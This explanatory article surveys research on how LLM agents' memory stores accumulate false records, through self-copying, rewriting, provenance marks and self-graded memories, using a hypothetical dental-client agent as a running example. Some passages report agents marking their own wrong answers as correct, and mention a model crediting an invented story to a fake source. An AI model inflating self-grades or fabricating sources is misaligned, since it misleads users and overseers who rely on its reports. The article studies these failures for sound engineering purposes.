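Zhang and Li tested the gate on sets in which half of the candidate facts were false. On short synthetic texts with clear answers, 1.2% of the facts it admitted were false, and it rejected no correct ones. On two sets of longer conversations, 34.1% and 36.7% of the admitted facts were still false. On the first, which had 50 pairs of true and false facts, the gate also rejected 42% of the correct facts.

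In the conversation tests, the researchers put the correct facts into memory beforehand, and the gate looked there for evidence when judging new claims. If the memory had contained the false version instead, the gate might well have favoured false claims, much as the majority gate did.

Such a check can catch invented facts only if it uses the right source text. The agent's own summary would support the Harlow date, and only the database result would show that the date was a guess. Zhang and Li assume that the designer supplies the right text.

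Another change replaced one of the eight retrieved records with the agent's own previous answer. When 10% of the records were false at the start, this helped or made no difference in four of the five models. When 90% were false, it made one model worse and made no clear difference in the other four.

### Marks that show who wrote a record

The fourth intervention marked each record with its source. Chen and colleagues ran the five models on the same task with and without the marks. They predicted that when 90% of the initial records were false, the marks would lower both the final share of false records and the rate of copying, each in at least four models. The false share fell in two models and the copying rate in three, so both predictions failed. When 10% of the initial records were false, the marks were harmless in four of the five models.

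The marks did change individual models' copying rates, but not in the same direction. One model's rate fell from 0.799 to 0.220 with the marks, and another's rose from 0.309 to 0.580. A developer who tested only one of these models might have concluded that marks solve the problem or make it worse, depending on the model.

The marks had no consistent benefit because authorship didn't separate true records from false ones. After the first ten records, the agent wrote everything. In Gemma's recovering run almost all of its own records were true, and in the other run they were all false, yet the mark was the same. Bayes' rule puts this more generally. The chance that a marked record is false is:

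P(false | mark) = P(mark | false) × *f* / P(mark)

If true and false records carry the mark equally often, P(mark | false) equals P(mark), and the result is *f*. The mark then gives the model no information about whether the record is true.

To test this explanation, the team kept the wording of the marks but changed which records received them, making the marks accurate, systematically wrong, or random. In all five models, the false share was lowest with accurate marks and highest with wrong ones. Stores with random marks ended 85.6% false on average, above the 66.4% midpoint between the other two conditions. The models may have treated the random marks as informative.

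Two further versions used partly accurate marks, and in every model the stores did not improve steadily as the marks became more accurate. These tests again used few topics, so they give little idea of how accurate a mark has to be before it helps.

Kwon's "unverified" tags helped where the agent could escalate a doubtful request, but not where it had to keep a running total. As with the running total, the software in this loop required a figure at every step. For Harlow, a label naming the agent would be the same on both records, while one reading "copied from the customer database" would appear only on the billing contact.

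### Stores that overwrite or weigh their records

All of these results come from stores devoted to one topic, most of them about invented companies. In each, the agent answered the same question 150 times and saved every answer separately. Many real systems merge duplicates, which would prevent 150 repetitions from counting as 150 records. Chen and colleagues make no claim about how often deployed stores go wrong this way. They are unusually thorough in reporting their own failures, listing 37 of their 87 graded claims as withdrawn, failed, undecidable or otherwise limited. But they planned to release their code and raw results only after the paper was accepted, so outsiders could not check the figures when the preprint appeared.

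The ceiling in particular depends on never deleting anything. If the software can overwrite records, the store can become entirely false or entirely free of errors.

*RoMeRL* (2026) describes a memory of this kind. It gives each task a small, fixed set of slots, each holding the record of one past run and a score for how useful that record has been. One slot always holds the most recent failed run, so a new failure replaces the old one and failures can't pile up. Agents with this memory averaged 0.753 after ten rounds, compared with 0.672 for agents without memory, across tests that included household tasks in a simulated environment. These scores measure task success, not how many of the stored records were accurate.

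Chen and colleagues call it the closest result to their own, because it also asks how much of a memory is wrong in the long run. With overwriting, that question can have a single answer. In the simplest case, a correct slot goes wrong at each update with probability *a*, and a wrong slot becomes correct with probability *b*. The share of wrong slots then settles at:

*a*/(*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.10, one slot in six will be wrong in the long run, however many were wrong at the start. A store that only adds records has no such fixed level, and its early records can determine its long-run error rate. The formula assumes that errors keep getting corrected. If the agent writes each new version by copying the old one, *b* may be close to zero, and almost every slot will eventually be wrong.

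Overwriting a record can also make an agent's memory worse. According to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, many recent systems revise their memory after every interaction on the assumption that a revision will at worst make no difference. The paper's experiments showed that revisions can do harm, and it recommends keeping the record of what happened separate from the lessons drawn from it.

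Another approach keeps every record but doesn't let the agent commit to one conclusion. Belief Memory (Liao et al., 2026) stores several candidate conclusions, each with a probability that rises or falls as observations come in. The agent sees all the candidates at once, so for Harlow it might see both a 12-month and a 24-month term.

The probabilities come from a Noisy-OR rule, which in its basic form treats each supporting observation as an independent chance that the conclusion is right. If each observation alone would give a conclusion a probability of 0.3, five of them would give:

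1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83

Raising a conclusion's probability after five observations is reasonable if they are five separate readings of a contract. If they are the agent's own notes, all based on the same guess, the probability should stay at 0.3. Chen and colleagues don't know whether accumulating false observations would raise the probabilities in Belief Memory in this way. They propose running their loop with Belief Memory's rule in place of the plain list of records, but have not yet done so.

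## How false notes produce further false notes

In Chen and colleagues' loop, the agent answered the same question 150 times, so a false record could only produce more records on the same point. An agent in real use also acts on its notes. The log of those actions goes into memory, and when a model later writes new notes from the log, the error can reappear in different words and about a different client.

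### A rule, a run and another rule

Suppose that after its work on Harlow Dental, the supplier's agent saves a general rule to add a year to the start date if the renewal date is missing. In November it applies the rule to another client, Moss Veterinary, and books a renewal call. Nobody has objected by the time the task closes, so the log lists it as a success. At the end of the month, a model reads the successful runs and writes a tip to book renewal calls two weeks before a contract's anniversary. The manager then learns that Harlow's contract runs for two years and deletes the rule, but the tip remains. If the manager deletes the tip as well, next month's review can produce the same tip again from the log of the Moss run.

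*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and distinguishes it from propagation, in which later tasks retrieve and reuse the same faulty rule. In reproduction, the error reappears in a newly written rule, and the model that writes it need not have seen the old one. The copy function doesn't cover this case, because the falsehood reaches the next record through the agent's actions.

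For a single round of rule-writing, Wang and colleagues split the chance of reproduction into three factors:

P(faulty rule drawn from such runs and stored) = *q* × *α* × *η*

The chance that a round adds a faulty rule in this way is *q* × *α* × *η*, where *q* is the chance that the model works from at least one run in which the agent had a faulty rule in view, *α* is the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and *η* is the chance that the system stores that rule. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the result is 0.18. A filter on new rules would lower *η*. Deleting the old rule stops the agent from reusing it, but doesn't change the logged runs or any rules already drawn from them. To bring *q* to zero, someone would have to set aside every run in which the agent had the faulty rule in view, which is possible only if the store records what the agent had in view during each run. The formula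 describes one round and doesn't imply that errors must accumulate.

### Stores of runs, of rules and of both

If stored rules can carry errors forward, an agent might do better to keep only its logs. Wang and colleagues tested this with three open models on three sets of text-based tasks: household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and elementary science experiments in ScienceWorld. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then attempted a separate set of test tasks with its memory fixed. The test sets had 134, 100 and 60 tasks, and the team ran everything three times.

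One version of the agent stored raw runs, one stored rules and summaries drawn from them, and one stored both. A fourth used the team's own design, Anti-Persistence, which stores raw runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it retrieves a few similar runs. It either shows them to the agent unchanged or has the model use them to write guidance, which can be action patterns, an overall plan or warnings based on failures. It chooses among these options based on what worked on similar tasks, and discards any guidance when the task ends.

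The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved after the tenth round.

| Model and tasks | No memory | Raw runs | Rules | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
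| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Rules alone did worse than the raw runs they were drawn from in seven of the nine settings, and so did rules and raw runs together. Llama solved 20.0% of the ScienceWorld tasks with raw runs but 7.2% with both, fewer than with no memory at all. Rules alone still beat no memory in every setting, so the agents did learn something from them.

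Gemma was the exception, doing better on WebShop and ScienceWorld with both kinds of memory together than with raw runs alone. On ScienceWorld the combination also beat Anti-Persistence, but only by 2.2 points, with a spread of 6.3 points between runs. Anti-Persistence came first in every other setting except Gemma on ALFWorld, where Reflexion, an older method that stores an agent's written reflections, reached 98.0%. Gemma also scored highest of the three models when none had memory. Stronger models may write better rules or follow bad ones less often, but three models are too few to tell.

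### Discarding rules after use

Unlike a plain store of runs, Anti-Persistence also writes guidance and learns when to use it. A narrower test kept the guidance and varied only whether the system then discarded it or stored it for later tasks. Storing it lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen's fell from 96.0% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% on WebShop. The test did not include Gemma, the model that had sometimes gained from stored rules.

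These drops don't prove that the stored guidance was false, since correct advice on heating an egg can still distract an agent that has to find a lamp. Two smaller experiments help to distinguish faulty guidance from guidance supplied at the wrong time. In the first, GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule before Qwen's memory could store it. This raised the rules-only store's success on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%, so some of the rejected rules had probably been harmful. In the second, Wang and colleagues added the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, and success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Either the vetting missed many faulty rules or sound rules can also reduce success.

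In the other experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps. One skill in each pair gave a correct procedure and the other an incorrect one. Qwen solved 23% of 30 tasks with no skills, 40% with the correct skills (about five more tasks) and 20% with the incorrect ones (about one fewer). Discarding every rule may therefore do more harm than good, provided that somebody can tell which rules are correct. However, the test was small and measured only the immediate effect of a skill, not the effect of any new rules drawn from the resulting runs.

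Wang and colleagues tested pruning with an adapted version of AutoRefine, a method that scores stored skills by how often they accompany success. Every two rounds, it deleted the lowest-scoring fifth of the well-tested skills. On Llama and Qwen, it beat the ordinary store of rules in one of six settings, tied in one and did worse in four. It also wrote and retrieved skills differently from the ordinary store, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

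### Whether faulty rules have faulty descendants

None of these comparisons traces an error from an old rule to a new one, but an appendix to *More Memory, Worse Agents* comes closer. It flags a stored rule if the agent retrieved it at least three times and had a success rate at least five percentage points lower on the test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from runs with a flagged rule in the agent's context were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

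Task difficulty could produce this association without any inheritance. An agent retrieves rules about hard tasks when it faces hard tasks, so those rules look harmful. Rules drawn from those runs are also about hard tasks, and will look harmful for the same reason. The flags are also crude, because when a rule has been used only three times, one failure moves its success rate by 33 points. The analysis compared flags, not the content of the rules, so a flagged rule and its flagged descendant might have had different faults. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes, and they say they did not recheck the totals against the underlying logs. Their experiments are good evidence that keeping rules can hurt, but weaker evidence that error reproduction is the reason.

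### Correct solutions and faulty notes

Agents often fail at their tasks, so a faulty rule may simply come from a failed run. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* excludes that explanation by giving the model correct solutions to learn from. In its main test, ARC-AGI Stream, the model sees pairs of coloured grids and must write a Python function that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The function might, for example, need to recolour every shape inside a frame.

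In the streaming test, GPT-5.4 received 400 solved puzzles one at a time and had to update its notes after each. It then tried 50 new puzzles of the same types. The researchers varied what it could do to its notes.

| What memory held | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6 |
| Notes that the model could rewrite in place | 43.2 |
| Append-only notes, with earlier notes in view | 50.0 |
| Notes that the model could add or delete but not edit | 64.0 |
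| Append-only notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0 |
| Raw logs in natural language | 70.4 |
| Raw logs with the solution code | 76.6 |

The gap between 43.2 with rewriting and 50.0 with append-only notes could be chance. The lower figure is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6.8, while the higher one is reported without a standard deviation and may come from a single run. Models with append-only notes are also at a disadvantage because they can't delete bad ones. A fairer comparison is with the version that allowed deletion but no editing, which scored 64.0, about 21 points above the version with rewriting.

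Hiding the earlier notes is the condition that most directly tests whether errors reproduce, since it shows how much old notes influence new ones. It raised the append-only score by 20 points. The model had evidently been carrying early mistakes into later notes, even though each new puzzle came with a correct solution. But hiding the old notes no longer helped when GPT-5.4 updated the notes after every eight puzzles instead of every one.

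The researchers attribute the remaining gap between 70.0 and 76.6 to information the model lost when it first condensed each puzzle. But the logs that scored 76.6 contained working code, and the natural-language logs did no better than the best notes, so some of the advantage of raw logs on this test may come from having code to copy.

The same team also took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it build up notes from the correct solutions over ten rounds. It then solved only ten of the 19. Part of that drop is a selection effect, because choosing puzzles the model had just solved guaranteed a perfect starting score. A larger follow-up used 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least half the time. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of note-taking. It failed 13 of the puzzles on all ten attempts. A model with an even chance of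 solving a puzzle would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand, so the notes must have made it worse at these puzzles.

The researchers read the notes and found that the model had merged different types of puzzle, extended procedures to cases they didn't fit and deleted exceptions. They write that memory in this state "accumulates assertions that were never true". Every solution the notes were based on was correct, and the errors arose while the model was rewriting them.

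Accuracy still declined when a capable coding agent managed its own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above where it started. The team also tried to make a damaged store usable by optimising the prompt of the model that read it. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the winning prompt worked by telling the model to treat its notes as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning. Like Kwon's distrust instruction, this improved the reader's results without correcting the false notes. The model could also reason from the worked examples that came with the puzzles, but most memories of a client come with nothing similar.

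### Agents that grade their own work

In ordinary use, agents aren't given correct solutions, so many systems let the agent grade its own runs and store the grades. The agent later uses these grades to decide which runs to imitate. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies how the grades go wrong.

They write *r* for the grade that the agent gives a memory and *U* for its true worth, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The bias of the grade is *b* = *r* − *U*, and *n* is the number of times the agent reuses the memory. What they call the Echo Gap is present when two conditions hold:

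E[*b* | *U* = 0] > 0

Cov(*b*, *n* | *U* = 0) > 0

The top line means that the agent overrates its wrong memories on average, and the bottom line means that it reuses the most overrated ones most often. When grades can only be 0 or 1, an agent meets the top condition by marking just one wrong answer as correct, so the size of the bias is more informative. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and GPT-5.4 41%. These figures don't rank the models, because the method of establishing the right answers differed between them. Asadolahi and colleagues also report a positive association between overrating and reuse, but not its size. Such an association is almost inevitable in a system that retrieves memories by their grades.

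In one set of 300 memories from Haiku, the agent had marked 144 as correct, but only 15 of those were, so the questions must have been hard. These figures imply that the agent marked at least 45% of its wrong answers in this set as correct, more than the 31% reported for the same model. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A later task that relied on a memory marked correct in this set would usually have relied on a false one.

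Asking other models to regrade these memories helped little. GPT-5.4's grades raised the correlation between grade and truth from 0.22 to 0.32. When three models from the GPT-5.4 family all agreed on a grade, they were right only 21% of the time. Stronger graders were better at recognising the truth, but they tended to make the same mistakes as Haiku. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81. Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that a useful check must make different errors from the agent's, which a more capable judge does not automatically do.

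Recalibrating the scores can't replace such a check. If a true memory and a false one both have a grade of 1, any formula that takes only the grade as input will give them the same new score. The two Harlow records, one guessed and one copied from the database, pose the same problem.

To test whether inflated grades harm an agent's work, the team used BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes along with their grades. It answered 52.4% correctly without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. A third version, which answered 56.9% correctly, lowered the stored grade of any episode that showed signs of failure, such as a query that crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that did not appear in the question. Such a name suggests the agent copied it from an unrelated memory.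 The figures are averages of two runs, in which the third version beat self-grading by 1.9 and 3.9 points.

The correction changed only the labels, not what the memories contained or which ones the agent retrieved. Of the episodes it marked down, 90% were wrong, compared with 46% of episodes overall. That fits Chen and colleagues' result with accurate marks. The self-graded memories were still slightly better than none, so inflated grades reduced the benefit of memory on this test but did not eliminate it.

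The evidence that errors fed on themselves is less secure. The agent gave wrong answers 32% of the time when none of the retrieved episodes was wrong but marked as correct, and 61% of the time when all of them were. Asadolahi and colleagues put this into a model of the loop in which *e*(*p*) is the agent's error rate when a share *p* of its trusted memories is wrong:

*e*(*p*) = 0.32 + 0.38*p*

The grader passed 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, so the share of new trusted memories that are wrong is:

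0.76*e* / (0.76*e* + 0.90(1 − *e*))

The loop settles where this share equals *p*, at about 0.45. The observed share was 0.42. Without feedback, *e* stays at 0.32 and the formula gives 0.28. The team treats the difference as a measure of compounding.

But an error rate of 32% is too low for an agent without feedback. The agent that had no memory at all got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same grader had marked its answers, the share of wrong ones among those it passed would have been:

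0.76 × 0.476 / (0.76 × 0.476 + 0.90 × 0.524) ≈ 0.43

That is as close to the observed figure as the loop model's prediction, and it involves no feedback. The databases with clean sets of memories were probably easier, which would explain why the agent did so well with those memories. The team found the link between bad memories and errors at every level of question difficulty, but those levels may not capture everything that makes a database hard. The gain from correcting the labels is better evidence that bad memories caused some of the errors.

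### Claims that survive every rewrite

Errors are even harder to trace in a running summary than in a store of rules. At each step, a model writes a new summary from the previous summary, the last action and the latest observation, and the new version replaces the old one. Suppose the summary wrongly records that the agent has already switched on a stove. The next few observations are about a pan in another room, so nothing in the model's input contradicts the claim, and the model copies it into each new summary. Ten successive summaries may then agree about the stove only because the model kept copying the same mistake.

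Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, use the term "self-consistency bias" for the persistence of false claims already present in the incoming summary. They treat inventing a new false claim as a separate failure. They followed individual claims through one run of a baseline agent and found false ones that persisted even after observations that should have corrected them. They distinguish these from claims that return after being corrected and from claims that disappear without a correction. Because this evidence comes from a single run, it shows that false claims can persist in this way but not how often they do.

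Gemini saw nothing on the screen that proved it wrong during its search for the Tea. The agent that Choi and colleagues followed kept some of its claims even after receiving evidence against them.

They also trained the summary-writing model with four additional objectives and compared the results on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. One objective penalised the model if a change to the old summary caused a larger change in its internal representation of the new one. If every update instead shrinks a difference to 80% of its size, about 11% is left after ten updates (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), so an early error would fade. But a true fact that appears only in the old summary would fade in the same way, and an agent might forget that it had switched on the stove.

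The objective with the best task scores was predicting a reward related to the agent's progress, which also scored higher than all four objectives combined. Choi and colleagues do not claim that this proves the summaries were more accurate, and they argue that tests should count both the errors that persist and the true facts that remain.

### False facts and overgeneralised lessons

A checker can test a claim about a stove or a renewal date by looking at the stove or the contract. Many of the rules in these experiments are harder to judge. "Add a year to the start date" may be right for most of the supplier's clients but wrong for Harlow. A checker that compared the rule with the run that produced it could find no conflict. To catch the error, the checker would need to know about a client with a longer contract, or the rule would have to specify which contracts it covers.

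*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* gives several examples of lessons that lost the conditions under which they applied. In ALFWorld, notes on picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. On a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, the researchers compared a store that merged lessons from all the tasks so far with one that held lessons from the current task only. By a judge model's count, the merged store gathered overgeneralised notes about five times as fast. According to one of its abnormal notes, some combustion tasks may require using a lighter directly on a marshmallow when boiling is not possible. The wording is cautious, but a reader can't tell which tasks the note is about.

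Most of these experiments measured task success, so they show more about overgeneralised lessons than about false facts. The two can be connected, for example when an agent guesses a renewal date and then turns it into a rule for every client.

Keeping raw logs doesn't remove the risk either. A study by Xiong and colleagues, which Choi and colleagues cite, found that mistakes in stored experiences spread to later tasks when agents retrieved and followed those experiences. A log of the first Monday with Harlow would include the guessed date as well as the empty renewal field.

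There are also good reasons to condense logs, which grow for as long as the agent works. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of runs that Anti-Persistence retrieved from five to ten, Qwen's success fell from 96.0% to 91.3% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 48.7% on WebShop, so showing the agent more of its history is not a solution. Their design also saved little work. It averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for raw runs and 10.2 for rules, and these counts don't measure how much text each call contains. *Useful Memories* recommends raw logs for now, but it also predicts that agents will eventually need to condense what they have learned.

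Distilled notes did better than logs in some comparisons. On AppWorld, a method called ACE, which keeps a growing set of written strategies, reached 76% with Qwen3.5-27B when it had access to correct answers, compared with 73% for the best use of logs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it reached 74% without those answers, compared with 70% for logs. Logs did better with the other two models on AppWorld and with all three models on ALFWorld.

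How often a model rewrites its notes may matter as much as whether it rewrites them at all. When GPT-5.4 updated its puzzle notes after every 32 examples instead of after each one, its final accuracy was 59.0% rather than 43.2%. It was less likely to mix up different types of puzzle when it saw more examples at once. The supplier's agent might also benefit from writing its rules once a quarter, when the evidence is more likely to include a client with a two-year contract.

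## Memory stores that keep each fact tied to its source

Raw logs soon become too long for an agent to read, but without them it has nothing to check its notes against. A memory store can therefore keep both and link each note to the part of the log it came from. Two systems from 2026, Agent Zero Memory and TierMem, do this. Their developers tested how well the systems answer questions about long histories, but not whether the links reduce the number of false memories.

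### Agent Zero Memory

In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) describe a system built at their company, Zero Labs, that stores a user's chats, files and data from connected services such as email. The system keeps this raw material, and the agent can search it. In the background, a language model condenses the material into a timeline of events, and an agentic process links the people and projects in those events into a graph. A third store, the documentary memory, holds facts that should last, such as the user's profile and standing preferences.

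Every stored item *x* carries a provenance record with three parts:

π(*x*) = ⟨*o*(*x*), *t*(*x*), *ev*(*x*)⟩

The origin *o*(*x*) is one of five values: scan, inference, document, dialogue or manual entry. The creation time *t*(*x*) never changes. The evidence pointer *ev*(*x*) leads back to a raw source, sometimes through intermediate summaries.

The raw sources are kept separate from the distilled memory, so a bad summary can't damage them. The system also separates the documentary memory from the agent's inferences, which it may revise later. Zhu and Wu write that the documentary memory "cannot invent or drift" from the user's curated notes, because fixed rules map those notes into it. However, their outline of the build process lists the same memory among the outputs of a language model's analysis, so it is unclear how strict this separation is.

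The system adds new records without overwriting old ones. If a user moves a launch from March to May, the store keeps both dates and records when the user gave each. Mem0, by contrast, may replace the old value, which also removes the evidence that anyone corrected it. The drawback of keeping old records is that false ones remain after they are corrected, so the agent has to prefer the correction every time it retrieves both.

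When a request arrives, a small classifier decides whether it needs memory at all. If it does, three searches run at once, one in each store, and each can open raw sources as needed. The system combines their results into an answer, a set of citations *C* and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Zhu and Wu call their main safeguard the citation lock. If *O* is the set of items the model actually opened, the lock requires that:

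*C* ⊆ *O*

Every claim in the answer must also have support from an item in *C*. A model that can't assemble such a set must abstain.

Software can guarantee only the first condition, by refusing a citation to an item the model never opened, so Zhu and Wu's conclusion that fabrication is "structurally excluded" goes too far. Whether an opened item supports a claim depends on meaning, and the paper describes no separate check for it. A model could open the record of Harlow's start date and cite it for a guessed renewal date. The confidence value doesn't solve this problem, because Zhu and Wu leave calibration to future work. A value of 0.9 doesn't yet mean that the answer is right nine times in ten.

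The agent's own statements are a harder problem. Agent Zero Memory treats past chats, including sessions with other agents, as raw sources. Zhu and Wu class memory read directly from chats and files as factual and "true unless the source changes". That includes a chat in which an agent guessed a renewal date. The searches can filter by speaker, which would help, but the paper doesn't explain whether the system gives an assistant's statements less weight. The system can't ignore them, because users sometimes want to know what the assistant told them, and LongMemEval tests this.

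### High scores and a missing comparison

Agent Zero Memory answered 95.6% of LongMemEval's 500 questions correctly and 93.6% of LoCoMo's 1,540. The best rival scores Zhu and Wu found were 94.87% on LongMemEval, for Mastra, which keeps a log of observations in the context window, and 92.5% on LoCoMo, for Mem0. The lead on LongMemEval is about four questions in a single run. Zhu and Wu took the rivals' scores from published reports, which used different judges and prompts, and they warn that the comparison is not controlled.

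Zhu and Wu then kept the memory fixed and varied the language model. Eight models scored between 92.2% and 95.6% on LongMemEval, which they attribute to the quality of the memory. The LoCoMo results fit this explanation less well, because GPT-5.4 mini scored 81.1%, more than 12 points below the best model. The LongMemEval results don't include GPT-5.4 mini.

The only ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what it contributes, was of search. With GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy was 95.2% when the agent could search both by meaning and by keyword, but fell to 94.0% with meaning alone, 93.4% with keywords alone and 93.6% with exact text matching. Zhu and Wu write that each restricted version still beat the strongest rival, which they credit to the stores and how the agent reads them, but in the figures they report, all three versions scored below Mastra.

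No test removed the source fields, the separation of facts from inferences, or the citation lock. Zhu and Wu plan to remove each of the three memories and the classifier in turn, which would leave the lock untested. Both benchmarks score only the answers, not the stored records. A direct test would put an agent's own false answers into two copies of a store, only one of which has the source fields and the lock, and compare how often the agent repeats those answers with each copy.

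### TierMem and the return to the log

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TierMem, an unrelated system with a simpler design. It saves the whole conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens, which never change, and writes short summaries that link to the pages they came from. A small trained model, the router, takes the question and the retrieved summaries and predicts whether the summaries are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages and can then search further, for up to three rounds.

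The table compares TierMem with versions that always use summaries or always use the log. The token figure for the router version includes the tokens the router reads.

| Measure | Summaries only | With router | Always the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo accuracy (%) | 75.5 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| LongMemEval accuracy (%) | 67.8 | 75.2 | 80.8 |
| Input tokens per LoCoMo question | 260 | 3,980 | 7,398 |
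| Seconds per LoCoMo question | 1.2 | 6.8 | 17.2 |

The router recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost to summarising on LoCoMo and a little over half on LongMemEval. The paper's headline saving of 54% in input tokens falls to 46% when the router is included.

These gains come mainly from restoring lost detail. Of the 378 LoCoMo questions that the summaries-only version got wrong, 41% failed because the retrieved summaries lacked the information and 29% because they were too general, as when "her home country" replaced "Sweden". The router can detect that a summary doesn't name a country, but a false memory has no such gap. The router is instructed to answer from the summaries if they state the answer explicitly, and "Renewal date: 9 November" does. TierMem would therefore probably give the wrong date without opening the page that shows the empty field. During training, a judge with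 access to the right answer could mark such a summary as insufficient, but in use the router has only the question and the summaries.

Zhu and colleagues tested the links directly by removing them, so that the system had to search the whole log. LoCoMo accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.6%, a difference of about 23 questions. They attribute the difference to the links helping the system find better evidence. On the questions where both versions consulted the log, the linked version answered six more correctly. But it also answered six more correctly where both versions used only summaries, and the links play no part in those answers, so some of the difference may be chance. The test also measures how well the system finds evidence, not how many of its records are false.

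After consulting the log, TierMem can add what it found to the summaries. Zhu and colleagues ran the same questions three times, updating the summaries between runs. The number of questions answered from summaries rose from 932 to 1,245, while overall accuracy fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.5%. Accuracy stayed at 85.0% in a version that could also edit existing summaries. Zhu and colleagues call the new entries verified, but their published prompt for checking them includes only the question and the candidate facts. Unless the candidate facts include their quotations, the judging model can't compare them with the log.

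### The Harlow date as a full record

A useful record needs at least a claim, a producer, a pointer to the evidence, a time and a verification status. The table shows the false Harlow record rewritten in that form, next to the true record that looked just like it after consolidation.

| Field | Renewal date | Billing contact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harlow Dental's contract renews on 9 November | Harlow Dental's billing contact is M. Osei |
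| Producer | The agent's model, which assumed a 12-month term | The customer database |
| Evidence pointer | Query result of 5 October: start date 9 November last year, renewal date empty | Query result of 5 October: billing contact field |
| Time | 5 October, 10:14 | 5 October, 10:14 |
| Verification status | Not checked against the contract | Matches the database as of 5 October |

The renewal date is still wrong, but anyone who reads the full record can see that it is a guess and that checking the contract would settle it. The pointer also records that the agent looked for a renewal date and found none, which the agent's original note left out.

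A source label's reliability depends on who or what fills in its fields. In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues distinguish links that software logs during a run, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares itself, and they consider the last kind the weakest. Software can log the time, the query and whether a value came from a tool or from the model. If the model filled in the producer field, it might write "customer database" beside its own guess, much as Claudius credited its invented story to a meeting with security staff.

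TierMem has a good way to reduce this risk for evidence pointers. The model copies out a quotation and the software searches the pages for it, so the model doesn't have to supply a page number, which it could make up. If the software can't find the quotation, however, it looks for a page that shares keywords with the claim. A page that mentions Harlow, renewals and November would pass that test even if it didn't give a renewal date.

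A log cannot supply a fact's verification status. According to Wang and colleagues, software can record that a model read a document, but deciding whether the document supports a claim always takes judgement. The status field should therefore name who made the check and what they compared. Models respond unevenly to "unverified" tags, so even an accurate status may not change what the agent does.

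### Where a citation can lead

Suppose someone doubts the Harlow renewal date and follows its pointer to the database result. The result contains a start date, but the renewal field is empty, so they can see within seconds that the renewal date was a guess.

Suppose the pointer leads to the summary that the agent wrote for the manager on the first Monday. That summary gives the renewal date as 9 November, as the record does, but the date is false. A search for the quotation would still find it, and the citation lock would accept the citation because the model opened the summary and the summary contains the claim.

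The citation proves that the agent once gave this date, which makes it good evidence if the user asks "What did you tell me about Harlow?", but it is no evidence about the contract. To check what the contract says, a reader would have to trace the summary back to a source outside the agent's own output. In Agent Zero Memory, the tracing may end too early, because a conversation turn counts as a raw source even when the agent wrote it.

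Reaching a tool reading doesn't guarantee the truth either, because the database itself may contain a clerk's typing error.

Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between what caused an action and what justified it. A false memory can cause an agent to act without justifying the action. The Harlow date caused the renewal call, and a log of the agent's steps would accurately record that, but the log would not show that the call was justified.

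### Finding everything that rests on a withdrawn claim

Once the manager learns that Harlow signed for two years, both the date and the actions the agent based on it need correcting. The agent has booked a call, drafted a price proposal and moved another client's review. A store that records which conclusions rest on which claims could list all of these actions.

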